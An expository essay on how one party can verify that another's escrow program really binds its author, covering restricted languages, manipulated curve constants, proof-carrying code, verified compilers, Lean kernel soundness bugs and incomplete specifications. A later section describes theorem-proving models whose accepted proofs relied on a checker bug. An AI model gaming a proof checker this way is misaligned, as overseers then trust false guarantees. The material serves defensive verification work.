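Bob could read 4,000 bytes of escrow software line by line. But a 6502 processor can't sign a report of what code it is running, so he would have to guard the machine or sit next to it for thirty days.

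### Languages that leave things out

Bob can also insist that Alice write the escrow in a language that makes certain tricks impossible. Bitcoin Script, which sets the conditions for spending bitcoin, has no loops or backward jumps, so each instruction runs at most once and every script ends. A script with ten yes-or-no branches has at most 1,024 paths, and a computer can examine them all. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns languages that can express any computation.

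Written out in words, the escrow would look like this:

```
if the spender picks the first branch:
    require the oracle's signature
    require Bob's signature
else:
    require that day 30 has come
    require Alice's signature
```

Bob can see that there are two ways to spend the deposit and that neither pays Alice before day 30. Unlike the original escrow, the script does nothing until somebody tries to spend the deposit. After day 30, Bob can still claim the deposit with the oracle's signature if Alice hasn't collected it.

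However, the script Alice shows him may not be the only one. Since the Taproot upgrade in 2021, people have been able to lock bitcoin with several alternative scripts and reveal only the one they use. They can also include a key that lets its holder spend the money without any script. Bob therefore has to see the complete set of scripts and make sure nobody holds such a key. The usual solution is to replace the key with a number derived from a public constant, for which nobody knows the matching secret.

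Two other languages are closer to Solidity but leave out some of its features:

| Language | What it forbids or changes | Earlier tricks and faults that this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, used on the Stacks blockchain | The blockchain stores the source code and interprets it directly. There is no recursion (a function calling itself), loops have a fixed limit, and nobody can re-enter a contract while it is running. | Compilers that change a contract's meaning, explorers that show the wrong source code, and the kind of re-entry that drained the pools at Curve |
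| Vyper, used on Ethereum | No inheritance (a contract taking over parts of another), no inline assembly, no recursion and no endless loops | The honeypot with two variables called "owner", which depended on inheritance, and Iglesias's consent flag, which required low-level access to storage |

Clarity still depends on its interpreter, which is itself a compiled program. But everyone on the network uses the same one, so Alice can't choose an old version with a convenient bug, as she could with a compiler.

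Vyper's restrictions make source code easier to read, but the compiler still has to translate it correctly, and the broken locks of 2023 showed that it might not. That same year, Vyper's developers disclosed that the compiler evaluated the arguments of some operations from right to left instead of left to right. Richards had won a contest by using a similar quirk in Solidity. A restricted language can also have such quirks, and its reputation for clarity may make readers less careful.

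Alice can still openly write herself a way out of the commitment in either language. A function that lets her change the deadline takes only a few lines, and so does a call to an oracle she controls. The languages' restrictions make such lines easier to find, but Bob still has to decide whether to accept them.

### Searching among simple programs

Alice can also exploit a simplicity rule by writing many simple programs and publishing the one that suits her. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015), written as mock advice to a saboteur, shows how well this works for constants used in cryptography.

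Much of the encryption on the internet uses an elliptic curve, given by an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. People generally use curves from published standards, so whoever sets the standard chooses a and b. If that person secretly knew how to break one curve in 100,000, they could try curves until they found a weak one and make it the standard.

To reduce this suspicion, some standards derive a and b from a familiar number such as e by a fixed procedure. Cryptographers call constants derived this way "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", after the magician's gesture. The author cannot change e but still chooses the procedure.

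The researchers had no secret weakness to plant, so they used a harmless stand-in and required the characters BADA55 to appear somewhere in a. They wrote a with 128 hexadecimal digits, which leaves 123 positions for a string of six. The chance of finding it in a random number is

123 / 16⁶ = 123 / 16,777,216,

or about 1 in 136,000. They then counted the choices that a standard's author could make without attracting attention:

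- They allowed 17 constants and their reciprocals, which makes 34.
- They could start reading a constant's digits in several places, which gave slightly more than two different results on average.
- They could round the result or cut it off, which gave another factor of 1.5.
- They could use ten versions of a respected hash function, the scrambling step that turns the constant into a and b.

Together, these choices give more than 1,000 procedures. By adding a few more choices, such as the length of a counter, the researchers identified millions of procedures. They ran about 2²⁰ of them (just over a million) in a few hours on their computer cluster, and could expect BADA55 to appear about eight times.

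They published one of the successful procedures with a plausible justification for each step, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that they had tried a million others. The procedure starts from the cosine of 1, because an older standard had already used the sine of 1. It uses the newest standard hash function at its highest security level. It flips every bit of the starting value for a to get the one for b, which avoids the kind of embarrassing overlap found in the numbers of Brainpool, an earlier standard. The procedure is also shorter and more natural than Brainpool's.

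Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, give the general formula. If a fraction ε of the options has the property that the author wants, and the author can try N independent options, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

For BADA55 this comes to 99.95 per cent. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, objected to an early claim that the method could reach one-in-a-million properties, because BADA55 could appear anywhere in *a* and was several times more likely than that. He was right about the demonstration, but by the formula, a search through 2²⁰ procedures would find a one-in-a-million property about 65 per cent of the time, so the claim was not far off.

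Familiar constants do restrict the author. When the researchers allowed themselves any random-looking starting value, which some standards permit, they met a target with odds of about 1 in 4 billion in seven hours on 41 graphics cards. This is not evidence that anyone has sabotaged a real standard, and the researchers say their paper is not a history of which standards were sabotaged.

They also discovered that Brainpool's published procedure doesn't produce most of its published curves. They could find no earlier mention of this, which suggests that hardly anyone had tried to reproduce the curves. A transparent procedure protects Bob only if somebody runs it and compares the output with the published values.

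The lesson applies less directly to the escrow's instructions, because Bob can read a line that pays Alice early, whereas a weak curve looks like any other. But the escrow also contains details whose consequences he can't work out by reading them. If Alice can make twenty yes-or-no choices about such details, she can search 2²⁰ versions for one that a compiler bug happens to turn to her advantage.

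The oracle's address is a more practical target. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, and many people check only the first and last few. If Bob compares four at each end, Alice can generate addresses until one matches the trusted oracle's in all eight places. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which a single graphics card can easily do. She can then report no breach, whatever happened. Bob can prevent this by comparing all 40 digits.

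### Standard programs agreed in advance

Bob can take away nearly all of Alice's choices by naming the exact program he will accept. Alice then fills in only the amount, the deadline, the names and the oracle. Bob can check the rest of the program by comparing texts, as CliqueBot does, and put all his effort into checking her entries.

He still has to decide whose standard to use. If he writes the standard himself, Alice has the same reasons to distrust him as he had to distrust her. A text that a third party published years earlier is safer for both, because its author knew nothing about their agreement. But this argument is weaker than it was for the 6502, because the chip's designers could not have foreseen warhead inspections, while anyone who publishes a standard escrow knows that people will put money in it.

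A popular standard may attract more careful reviewers than a private agreement between two people, but a single flaw in it affects everyone who uses it, as happened with OpenZeppelin's code for upgradeable contracts. Keeping the flaw secret is also more profitable because more money is at stake across all users.

If the program needs a random-looking number, Alice and Bob can choose it together:

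1. Each picks a secret random number and sends the other a fingerprint of it.
2. Once both have the other's fingerprint, they reveal their numbers and check them.
3. They add the two numbers, and the total wraps round like the hours on a clock.

The total is random if at least one of them picked at random, and neither can try a million versions. Whoever reveals last can see the total first and refuse to continue, so Bob should treat a refusal as a reason to end the negotiations. They could also choose the randomness for training a neural network this way, so that a dishonest trainer couldn't manipulate the numbers.

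### The price of simplicity

The escrow is short because the oracle decides whether Alice broke the agreement. A program that determines this itself is rarely simple, even if its code is short.

The grounded FairBot takes only a few lines, but one of them runs the opponent's program, so Bob has to understand that program too in order to predict what FairBot will do. Alice couldn't write FairBot in Bitcoin Script, because a language without loops can't run arbitrary programs. DupocBot is also only a few lines long, but a practical version would need a proof checker that Bob trusts. And if a program judges documents with a neural network, Bob can't read the network's billions of weights, however short the rest of the code is.

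A strict simplicity rule can therefore make Bob reject some good agreements. Suppose Alice can offer only a complicated program. With the payoffs used earlier, Bob should still accept it if he thinks it is more than one-third likely to be genuine. The rule makes more sense when a decoy could harm him much more than in that example.

Bob can also ask for a simple program that limits what a complicated one can do. A neural network might determine whether Alice broke the agreement, while a short escrow program holds her deposit and never returns it before day 30, whatever the network outputs. A backdoor could make the network miss a breach or report one that never happened, but it could not release her deposit on day 2.

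## Proof-carrying code and verified compilation

Bob could accept a complicated escrow if Alice proved that it never pays her early. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) showed how an author can attach such a proof to a program, so that someone who trusts neither the author nor the code can still run it safely. They called this proof-carrying code.

The reader in this case was an operating system's kernel. Users wanted to install small programs in the kernel because they run faster there, but a bad one can overwrite anything in memory.

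### How the method works

1. Bob publishes a safety policy. It defines which actions the program may take, under what conditions, and what it can assume when it starts.
2. Alice compiles her program, finds a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends Bob both.
3. Bob runs a condition generator, which goes through Alice's code instruction by instruction and builds a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
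4. Bob's proof checker tests whether Alice's text is a valid proof of that formula.

Necula (1997) explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that Alice and Bob both run the generator. Alice needs the formula so she can prove it, and Bob needs it to check that she proved the right one. If she changes the code afterwards, Bob's generator will normally produce a different formula, and her old proof won't prove it. If the old proof is still valid, the changed code also obeys the policy. From a digital signature, Bob would learn only who had sent the program.

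Alice has the harder job of finding the proof. Bob only has to check it, and he doesn't have to understand her code.

### A proof for the escrow

Suppose Bob's policy is that the program may pay Alice only if `today >= 30`. Every day, the escrow runs these lines:

```
if breach:             pay(Bob, deposit);   stop
if today >= deadline:  pay(Alice, deposit); stop
```

Because the lines repeat, Alice has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. She chooses "deadline = 30". The generator then asks for proofs of three statements, for every possible date and breach report:

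- The invariant is true on day 0. The program has just set the deadline to 30, so this becomes 30 = 30.
- The payment to Alice obeys the policy. If deadline = 30 and today ≥ deadline, then today ≥ 30.
- The invariant is still true at the end of the day. No line changes the deadline, so if it was 30 before, it is 30 now.

The payment to Bob adds nothing, because the policy restricts only payments to Alice. A checker can confirm all three proofs in a few steps.

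Now suppose Alice hides a trigger at the end of the day's instructions:

```
if message == secret_number:  deadline = today
```

A message on day 1 would move the deadline to that day, and she would get her 100 back on day 2. The generator works backwards through the code. For "deadline = 30" to be true after this line has changed the deadline, "today = 30" must be true before it. Alice would therefore have to prove

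deadline = 30 and message = secret_number ⇒ today = 30

for every date. This is false on day 1, so she can't prove it if the checker is sound. Bob rejects the program without having to guess the number or even notice the trigger.

### The first measurements

Necula and Lee tested their method on four packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network messages an application should receive. The filters they wrote had 8 to 47 instructions. Each filter and its proof together occupied 385 to 1,024 bytes, and the check took 0.78 to 2.35 milliseconds on a 175-megahertz workstation. When their software could find a proof without help, it took 5 to 10 seconds. The checker was about five pages of C.

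After this single check, the filters could run at full speed, about ten times faster than standard filters, which an interpreter checked as they ran.

Loops were more difficult, and for a checksum routine of 39 instructions, Necula and Lee had to write the loop's invariant by hand. The package was 1,610 bytes and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They considered invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs. They also warned that a proof can grow exponentially with the length of the program, although this had not happened in their examples.

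### What the reader still has to trust

The proof is about the executable, so Bob doesn't have to trust the compiler to enforce his policy. If a corrupted compiler inserted an early payment, Alice couldn't prove the formula. But Bob still relies on the condition generator, the proof checker, the logical rules the proof may use, and a processor that behaves as those rules assume.

A proof checker that works perfectly can still accept unsafe code if its rules are wrong. Special J was a proof-carrying code system for Java with built-in typing rules, which determine what kinds of data each instruction may use. Christopher League, Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov found that these rules were unsound, so the checker would accept a proof that unsafe code was safe, as long as each step followed the rules.

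Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed a design that prevents this. The code's author can assume only a minimal set of axioms and a description of what the processor's instructions do, and must prove any typing rule before using it. An unsound rule can't be proved from sound axioms. Bob also no longer has to trust the condition generator.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reports that a proof-carrying code system needed fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, about a tenth of what other such systems needed. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the project began in 1999 and had all its pieces in place by 2005.

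### Verified compilers

With proof-carrying code, Alice needs a new proof for every program and every policy. A verified compiler comes with one proof that covers every program it translates. Write S for the source code and E for the executable that the compiler produces from it. The theorem is:

if S has no undefined behaviour, then behaviours(E) ⊆ behaviours(S).

A behaviour is a possible sequence of inputs and outputs, including whether the program ever stops. The executable may have fewer behaviours than the source code allows. For example, C often leaves the order of calculation open, and the compiler picks one. But it can't do anything the source code rules out. The executable can't pay Alice before day 30 if the escrow's source code never allows it.

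Undefined behaviour is anything the language sets no rules for, such as reading an eight-byte number from memory as a four-byte one. Åkesson's winning contest entry did this, so the theorem would not cover it. A verified compiler also doesn't help if Bob misreads the source code. It would faithfully translate Forster's false timelock, including its swapped day and month.

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, a C compiler written by Xavier Leroy and his colleagues. They proved it correct with Coq, a proof assistant that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. Leroy reported in 2009 that the work had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, three-quarters of them proof. In *A Machine-Checked Model for a Java-Like Language, Virtual Machine and Compiler*, Klein and Nipkow proved the correctness of a compiler for Jinja, a small language that resembles Java.

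Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert and other C compilers for their 2011 paper *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

The faults the researchers found in CompCert were outside its proved part. Some were in the front end, which reads the C text and had no proof at the time. Others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that the processor could not represent, and the next tool in the chain rejected them. The researchers found no wrong translation in the proved part in about six years of processor time spent on CompCert.

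Attempting a proof of this kind would also have exposed the broken locks in Vyper. If the developers' definition of the language required functions that name the same lock to share it, they could not have proved the theorem for the faulty versions.

### How far this answers Thompson's attack

CompCert's theorem is about the compiler as written in Coq. Coq translates most of CompCert into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then produces the executable. If the OCaml compiler is corrupted in the way Thompson described, the CompCert executable can contain a backdoor even though the theorem is true.

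CakeML, a version of the programming language ML with a verified compiler, closes this gap. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens presented it in 2014. They defined the compiler inside the HOL4 proof assistant and ran it there on its own source code. Every step of a calculation in HOL4 is also a step in a proof, so the run produced both machine instructions and a theorem that they correctly implement the compiler. No earlier compiler had produced those instructions, so none could have added anything to them.

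CakeML's theorem goes further than double-compiling because it connects the executable to the language's definition, not just to the compiler's source code.

However, Bob still has to trust the processor, and he now has to trust HOL4, which was itself built with an ordinary compiler. A corrupted compiler could in principle recognise HOL4 and make it accept a false theorem about a backdoored CakeML. This would be much harder than Thompson's attack, and Bob could guard against it by replaying the proof on a copy of HOL4 built with a different compiler.

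Bob should be suspicious of a checker whose only evidence of correctness is its own approval. ezyang points out in *The new Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a trivial checker that always reports success would also approve itself. The developers of the language F* therefore proved their type checker correct in Coq before letting it check itself.

### Attacks on the proof checker

A dishonest author who can't prove a false statement can look for a bug in the proof checker. If Alice gets Bob's checker to accept one contradiction, she can derive any statement from it, including the claim that her two-day decoy obeys his policy.

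The best recent evidence comes from Lean, the proof assistant that Duclaux and colleagues used for their results about DupocBot. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns commands typed by a person or an AI model into a complete proof, called a proof term. A small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, then checks it. A fault that lets the kernel accept a false statement is called a soundness bug. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) still described such bugs as rare.

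Between July and September 2026, people working with AI models found at least five ways to make Lean accept a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for 22 July (Lean, 2026). The bug he found could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, which can happen because a Lean file may contain programs that run while Lean reads it.

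On 25 July Ramana Kumar, one of CakeML's creators, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which nobody has settled, is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof and reported no extra assumptions.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced this to a kernel bug. Some parts of a definition disappeared when the kernel expanded it, and the kernel never checked them. The disproof also passed a recent version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda checked those parts but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence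 but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1 and advised organisations to recheck existing security proofs with the corrected kernel. He quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, as saying, "This is going to keep happening."

In September, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more routes to a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. The checker nanoda also accepted one of them. Another overflowed a counter that Lean used to manage memory, so it required no mistake in the logic, and it needed a computer with at least 18 gigabytes free. According to the release notes, these bugs matter for proofs from an untrusted source, which is what Bob would get from Alice.

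*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, argues that proof checkers merely move the problem into complex software that AI systems can already exploit. This is a fair warning against relying on one checker. Bob can keep Alice's proof and run it through better checkers as they appear, whereas a reviewer's opinion is harder to recheck. But rechecking will not recover his money if Alice has already withdrawn the deposit.

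### How Bob can recheck a proof

Bob should use current versions of several checkers and find out whether they are independent. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the faulty part of the design. Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on collections of valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

A tool called Comparator isolates Alice's file while Lean processes it, so programs in the file can't interfere with the check. It can also run nanoda. Isolation would have stopped Hulin's exploit, but the Lean project warned that Kumar's worked even through Comparator, because the kernel accepted the invalid definition.

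For the escrow, Bob can avoid much of this risk by demanding a simpler kind of proof. The three statements can be proved using only basic logic and arithmetic, while Kumar's exploit relied on elaborate definitions of data types. Bob could use a checker that doesn't support such definitions and is as small as Necula and Lee's, which was five pages of C.

He should also refuse shortcuts that make the proof depend on the compiler again. Lean's `native_decide` command, for example, settles a question by running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses a mismatch between Lean's definition of an operation and its compiled code to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The operation was extracting one byte at an enormous position in a text. By Lean's definition the result was an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The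 kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of assumptions showed that the proof depended on compiled code.

Many other verification tools rely on a solver, a large program that decides whether a formula is true, instead of producing a complete proof for a small checker. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in one such solver, which could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs.

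### Theorems that look like other theorems

Even with a perfect checker, Bob can misread the statement that Alice proved. Freek Wiedijk's *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012) proposes a test for this, in which the proof assistant prints a statement and then parses its own output. If the result is a different statement, users can't rely on what the screen shows. Wiedijk calls a system Pollack-inconsistent if it can display a contradiction as a theorem in this way, even though its logic is sound. He named the problem after the researcher Randy Pollack and found examples in several proof assistants.

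Suppose Alice's file contains two constants that both display as `deadline`, one equal to 30 and the other to 2. She proves that the escrow never pays her before the second deadline. The proof is valid, but Bob thinks it is about day 30.

In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) suggested that the reader of an untrusted proof write the statement in a separate file and use a tool to compare its internal form with that of the statement in the submitted proof. How the statement is displayed then no longer matters. Proof-carrying code has this protection built in, because Bob's own generator produces the formula.

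Rute later mentioned a cruder trick, which is to put contradictory assumptions in front of the theorem. If Alice assumes that today is both before and after day 30, she can prove anything about today. Bob would see the added assumptions if he compared her theorem with his own statement.

### Proofs written by AI models

Writing proof-carrying code takes a lot of work, but AI models have made that work much cheaper. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) puts the stated computing cost at about $2,000, or $200 per result. Trail of Bits mentions a much larger example, Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean can check even though its 13 million lines are too many for anyone to read.

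These are proofs of mathematics, and proving something about a program may take a quite different amount of effort. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) asked language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs met a given specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates are not directly comparable. But Dafny and Verus rely on a solver, and only Lean gives Bob a complete proof that a small kernel can check. Much stronger models have appeared since the paper was published.

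Some AI-written proofs have passed because of bugs in the software. Versions of Lean before 4.20 had a bug outside the kernel, in `apply?`, a command that suggests the next step. Lean sometimes accepted a proof that used this command even though a step was missing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found at least three such cases among the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs.

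*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another attempt by the smaller version of this model, on a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition. The attempt looked like an ordinary proof by induction, but its central step tried several methods and then fell back on `apply?`. The file compiled, and the researchers found the gap only when they had Lean list the proof's assumptions.

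The model did not need to be told to cheat, because training that rewards every accepted proof also rewards those that exploit a bug in the proof checker. Alice could therefore unknowingly send Bob a false proof if she let a model write it and checked it with the same faulty software.

As proofs get easier to produce, Bob can reasonably ask for one, and he may become suspicious if Alice has none. But her failure to find a proof doesn't show that the escrow is a decoy. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider AI systems that propose proofs for a checker to test. Any such system that has to stop after a limited number of attempts will fail to prove infinitely many provable statements, however good its proposals are. Alice may be able to help by rewriting the program. Necula and Lee noted that an author can make a proof easier by inserting extra checks. In the escrow,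 she could check that today is at least day 30 directly before the payment to her. The policy would then follow from that one line, however complicated the rest of the program was, so she would no longer need the invariant.

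## Verified code whose specification omits an escape hatch

Suppose Alice sends Bob a proof that her escrow program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. Bob's checker correctly accepts the proof. If the specification omits a way for money to leave the escrow, Bob learns nothing about it from the proof. Alice can therefore publish a program that only appears to bind her, along with a valid proof.

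### A narrow claim and a full one

Suppose Alice's escrow still checks for a breach every day, but keeps its own date and has two new functions:

```
withdraw():
    require caller == Alice
    require today >= 30
    pay(Alice, balance)

set_date(d):          # corrects a clock that has drifted
    require caller == Alice
    today = d
```

She offers Bob a proof that before day 30, her call to `withdraw` always fails. As a formula, for every state s of the program:

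today(s) < 30 ⇒ `withdraw` fails in s.

This is true and easy to prove, because the second `require` enforces it. But `today` is a number the program stores, and Alice can change it.

Bob needs a claim about the money and the true date. Let T be the true date, which no call can change. Let s be any state that the program can reach through any sequence of calls, whoever makes them and whatever inputs they use:

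T < 30 ⇒ balance(s) = 100 or received_by_Bob(s) = 100.

The following calls satisfy the narrow claim and break the full one:

| True day | Alice's call | `today` afterwards | Balance afterwards | Narrow claim | Full claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `withdraw()` | 2 | 100 | Holds, because the call fails | Holds |
| 2 | `set_date(30)` | 30 | 100 | Holds | Holds |
| 2 | `withdraw()` | 30 | 0 | Holds, because `today` is no longer below 30 | Broken, because Bob has received nothing |

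Alice can't prove the full claim for this program because she would need an invariant such as "`today` equals the true date", and `set_date` breaks it. If a proxy lets her replace the code, the replacement counts as one of the calls, and the full claim is also false because she could install code that pays her.

A specification can leave room for Alice in several ways:

| Gap | What Alice can prove | What she does |
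|---|---|---|
| It covers only some functions | `withdraw` fails before day 30 | She calls another function, which sends the balance to an address she chooses |
| Its assumptions can't all hold | Anything | Whatever she likes |
| It trusts somebody | Only the administrator can move the deposit early | She is the administrator, and moves it on day 2 |
| It leaves out time or an input | The deposit stays until `today` reaches 30 | She changes `today` |
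| It promises safety but not payment | The deposit stays until the true day 30 | She breaks the agreement, and the program ignores the breach and returns her deposit on day 30 |

The last gap remains even in the full claim, because that claim is a safety property, a promise that something bad never happens. Bob also needs a liveness property, a promise that something good eventually happens. In this case, the promise would be that Bob gets the 100 if the oracle reports a breach by day 30.

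### Assumptions that never hold

Contradictory assumptions, which Rute warned about, make a theorem vacuous, meaning it is true but never applies to anything. Authors can also introduce such assumptions by accident.

SP1 Hypercube is a zero-knowledge virtual machine made by the company Succinct. In October 2025 Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to prove that the machine handles 62 instructions correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counts only 51 with complete and correct proofs. One of the other eleven is SLTI, which compares two numbers. Its code was correct, but because of a copying error its theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1, so the proof that Lean accepted showed nothing about the code.

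Four other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one byte. The theorem for JALR, a jump instruction, had an assumption that could be satisfied but was too strong. The processor standard requires the machine to clear the last bit of the address it jumps to, and SP1 did not do this. The theorem assumed that the address was already a multiple of four, so it didn't cover the inputs for which the missing step mattered. The standard's official tests exposed the fault. SP1 crashed on such inputs and produced no proof, so an attacker could at most have used the fault to stop the system.

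An always-true check has the same effect as a vacuous theorem. Chapar, a verified storage system, came with an example program in which one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". Another user who sees the post should also see the photo. Stripped down, the check was:

```
if post == "Uploaded":
    assert post != ""        # should have been: photo != ""
```

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports this error among the 16 faults found in Chapar and two similar systems. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools, and two in specifications.

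### What the models left out

The other specification fault was in IronFleet, a system that keeps several servers in sync. If the network delivers a request such as "pay Alice 100" twice, the servers should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A user who paid Alice twice as a result would probably call the omission a bug, but IronFleet's developers, who already knew about it, did not, because in their view it was outside the guarantee they had claimed.

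However, Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in the protocols that the three teams had proved correct, and found none. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained twelve protocol faults.

The most famous gap of this kind was in Wi-Fi. Under the WPA2 standard, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. In 2017 Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed how to read the traffic anyway:

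1. The device receives message 3, replies with message 4 and installs the key.
2. The attacker blocks message 4, so the access point sends message 3 again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time. This resets the counter that makes the encryption of every packet different.
4. The device repeats counter values it has already used, which lets the attacker decrypt packets.

The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates anyone during the handshake, so the theorems from 2005 are still true. They do not cover when a device installs the key. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented what it describes as the first model detailed enough to detect the attack. The standard is more than three thousand pages long, which may explain why earlier models left so much out.

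Sometimes a whole component has no specification. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million test runs, which found no memory faults in the proved code. But the part that unpacks archives had no theorems, and a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes crashed it. The tests also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

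A trusted role caused a much larger loss in April 2026, when an attacker took $292 million from an escrow contract run by the blockchain project KelpDAO. According to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), the contract worked as designed. It released tokens when a single outside signer approved a message, and the attacker had compromised that signer. Auditors had reviewed the contract, but there is no sign that anyone had formally proved it correct. A proof that it released tokens only with the signer's approval would have remained valid during the theft.

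### What Certora had proved about Balancer

Balancer is an exchange built on liquidity pools. Anyone who deposits tokens in a pool receives pool tokens, which represent a share of its contents. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that on 3 November 2025 attackers exploited a rounding error to take more than $100 million across nine blockchains.

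The verification company Certora had examined these pools in 2022. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists what it had proved:

- The pool tokens that users hold never add up to more than the total supply.
- Nobody can create pool tokens without adding assets to the pool.

Neither statement limits what a trader can gain from a series of swaps. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the contract multiplied that amount by a conversion rate and rounded the result down. At a rate of 1.058, a request for 17,000,000 units becomes 17,986,000, and rounding makes no difference. A request for 17 units should become 17.986 but is rounded down to 17, so the trader pays for about 5 per cent less than she gets.

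The attackers deliberately made the amounts this small. Balancer let them briefly owe pool tokens, so they traded pool tokens they didn't have for most of the pool's contents. They then used the rounding error to drive down the value of the pool tokens, which made it cheap to repay the debt.

Certora says two properties would have caught the fault: a trader who swaps one token for another and back should never end up with more, and no operation should lower the value of a pool token. It also admits that its proofs simplified the pool's arithmetic, which can hide small rounding errors. Certora sells verification and has a reputation to protect, but here it is in effect admitting that it proved too little, so there is little reason to doubt its account.

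Even someone who knows the right property may be unable to prove it. Balancer's newer version was too complex for a complete proof with Certora's tool. The company proved the swap-and-return property for a simplified pool and relied on tests for the rest.

### Wrong specifications in a cryptographic library

ML-KEM is a standard for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The company Cryspen implements it in its libcrux library, parts of which it has verified. Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (12 February 2026) that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), published the same day, described two errors in the formal specification and one false statement in a proof.

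One of the specification errors is easy to check by hand. To round a quotient to the nearest integer, a program adds half the divisor before it divides. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right number for a different function. With a divisor of 2, it therefore turned 0 into 1,664 / 2 = 832. The correct answer is 0, which the library's code returned.

No valid proof could have shown that the code met its specification. According to Symbolic Software, the mismatch went unnoticed because the project's build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The false statement that a 12-bit number always fits into one bit went unnoticed for the same reason, although Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified.

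Bhargavan had stressed that libcrux was young and only partly verified. He also reported that an older project, HACL*, had found two errors in its specifications in nine years of use. In both cases the code was correct, so his claim about the code can be right even if Symbolic Software's criticism is fair. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, has since counted thirteen faults in libcrux and a related library (*Verification Theatre*, 2026). Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

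### Mistakes and deliberate gaps

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone left a gap in a proof on purpose, so Bob can't use them to estimate how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

They do show that gaps can last. The flaw in the Wi-Fi handshake went unnoticed for 14 years and the one in the Balancer proofs for about three, and the ML-KEM specification had been wrong for 18 months. Many of the people who overlooked these gaps were experts who would have been glad to find them.

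Alice also has an advantage over honest authors because she can deliberately match an error in the code with one in the verification every time, since she writes both. Fonseca and colleagues point out that verified code can fail only if the code has an error and the verification has a matching error that hides it. If an honest author has a 5 per cent chance of a serious error in the code and, independently, a 5 per cent chance of a gap that hides it, both happen together one time in 400. In SLTI and ML-KEM, the proof side was wrong but the code was fine.

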